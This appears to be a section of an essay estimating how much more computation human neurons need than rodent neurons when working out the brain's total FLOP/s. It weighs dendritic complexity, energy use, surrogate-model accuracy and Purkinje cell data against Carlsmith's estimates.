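The rat network gives some sense of what different values of k would require. Most of its computation happens in the first layer, where the amount grows with the number of inputs. Doubling the inputs would multiply the whole network's compute by 1.6, and quadrupling them, which matches the highest ratio among the published synapse estimates, would multiply it by 2.9. Quadrupling the inputs and doubling the number of layers would bring k to 3.3, and also doubling the units in every layer would bring it to about 8. A k of 3 therefore corresponds roughly to the highest synapse estimates, while a k of 10 requires a human neuron that is also much harder to imitate.

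Brain compute estimates based on rodent neurons might be too low. Mark Harnett, a senior author on the first recordings from human dendrites, argued in the McGovern Institute's *Electrical properties of dendrites help explain our brain's unique computing power* that stronger compartmentalization could increase what a single cell can compute. Standard rodent models also lack dCaAPs. The network comparison between human and rat neurons left out dendritic sodium and calcium spikes in both species, so it can't rule out a large effect.

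Timing could also raise the compute estimates. Human layer 2/3 neurons can follow fluctuations three to four times as fast as those rat neurons can. If a model needs proportionally shorter time steps to reproduce this, it needs three to four times as much compute. But the detailed models in Carlsmith's table already use steps of 1 ms or less, which are nearly short enough.

These possibilities justify keeping k = 10 in the table, but there is little evidence for it. XOR, the best-known computation attributed to human dendrites, takes only three threshold units, or 36 operations if we count one per input and ten per nonlinear function, as in the sub-unit example. Adding one XOR computation to each of the 12.8 billion pyramidal neurons and running it every millisecond would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This is half of Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵, but less than 1% of an estimate that uses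 the Hodgkin–Huxley model. With 25 such sites per neuron, the addition would be about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, enough to raise a low estimate substantially but not a high one.

The higher Functional Complexity Index (FCI) of human neurons doesn't provide a value for k either, because it measures a network's error, not the compute needed to run it. The Hugging Face release gives a single file size of 59 MB per network, which suggests about 15 million weights. Running a network of that size would take about 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s whether it imitates a human or a rat neuron, which is close to the compute needed for the 2020 rat network.

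Energy use is another reason to doubt a large correction. According to Georgiev and colleagues, the cortex uses 271 picowatts per neuron in humans, 286 in mice and 485 in rats, including the supporting glial cells. A human cortical neuron has a much larger dendritic tree than a mouse neuron but uses about the same power, and 44% less than a rat neuron. If computation were proportional to energy use, k would be about 1 or lower. This inference is loose because neurons can differ in how efficiently they use energy, but it makes a tenfold increase in useful computation per cell harder to believe.

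### Does the detail matter to the task?

Extra complexity in a neuron raises the FLOP/s needed to match the brain only if the brain's abilities depend on that complexity. Carlsmith's approach relies on this principle. What happens inside a cell can affect a task only through the signals the cell sends to others, so a model can summarise or omit any process that leaves those signals unchanged.

Fairly simple models can predict much of a neuron's output. In one study that Carlsmith lists, a single-layer network explained 82% of the variation in the output of a detailed pyramidal neuron model. A two-layer network, roughly representing dendritic branches that feed a soma, explained 94%. In another study, a model with one nonlinear function for the whole dendritic tree predicted the voltage of a simulated layer 2/3 neuron with over 90% accuracy when the input resembled activity in a living brain.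 The brain might still depend on what these models miss. As Carlsmith points out, high average accuracy is weak evidence that a model gets the important signals right.

Circuits whose task is known provide a better test. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and related animals produce the rhythms that drive the stomach's muscles. Simulated versions of this circuit produce very similar rhythms with quite different synapse strengths and membrane properties, which suggests that a model doesn't need to copy each cell exactly. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that the cells' detailed mechanisms help the circuit switch smoothly between modes of operation, and that most models don't reproduce this. A circuit that generates a rhythm may also be a poor guide to the human cortex.

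The human recordings seem to weaken one argument that neurons do simple computations. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted reasoned that neurons began with simple functions, that evolution mostly recombined neurons, and that human neurons still don't seem very different from those of simple organisms. The unusual branching and sparse ion channels of human pyramidal neurons suggest that evolution also changed the cells. But these changes could have evolved to save energy or keep signals fast in a larger brain, so they don't show that each cell computes much more.

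A neuron that is hard to imitate isn't necessarily computationally powerful, either. Carlsmith compares it to a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's work. If a single living neuron learned a task thought to need a very large network, he would count that as very strong evidence for a high estimate of the brain's compute. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed training one to recognise handwritten digits, but Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that it could learn to do so.

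### Purkinje cells and the rest of the brain

The correction may also apply outside the cerebral cortex, for example to Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellar cortex. Masoli, Sanchez-Ponce and colleagues (2024), in *Human Purkinje cells outperform mouse Purkinje cells in dendritic complexity*, compared six human cells with 19 from mice. Total dendritic length averaged 20.2 mm in the human cells and 2.8 mm in the mouse cells, a ratio of 7.2. Both species had about two spines per micrometre, which gives about 38,400 spines per human cell and 5,100 per mouse cell.

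To estimate how many input patterns each cell could process separately, the researchers simulated regions of dendrite with 50 excitatory synapses each. They counted two regions as independent if stimulating one produced a response at the soma without changing the voltage in the other. The human cells could process 51 patterns separately and the mouse cells 8. If compute rises in proportion to the number of independent regions, k for these cells would be between 6 and 7, higher than the sub-unit comparison gives for pyramidal neurons.

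Most of this increase comes from the cells' larger size. The number of patterns rose slightly less than dendritic length, and branching followed a similar scaling rule in both species, which is not the case for layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons. An estimate based on human synapse counts would therefore already include nearly all of the increase.

The ratio is also uncertain. The human tracings came from two people, aged 66 and 92, and their dendritic lengths had a standard deviation of 15.2 mm. The mice were 27 days old. The researchers based their models' membrane properties on guinea pig Purkinje cells, which have 9.1 mm of dendrite. Comparing human cells with those instead would lower the length ratio to 2.2. The researchers had recordings from only three human cells and gave both species the same kinds of ion channels, so the simulations can't be used to tell whether human Purkinje dendrites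 work differently.

There are too few Purkinje cells to noticeably change a whole-brain estimate that assigns the same compute to every neuron. Even if there were 100 million of them, more than anatomists count, k = 7 would raise the total by less than 1%. Granule cells matter far more because they make up most of the nearly 70 billion neurons outside the cortex. If those neurons needed 50% more compute in humans than a rodent model assumes, the total would rise by about 40%, more than if every cortical pyramidal neuron needed three times as much.
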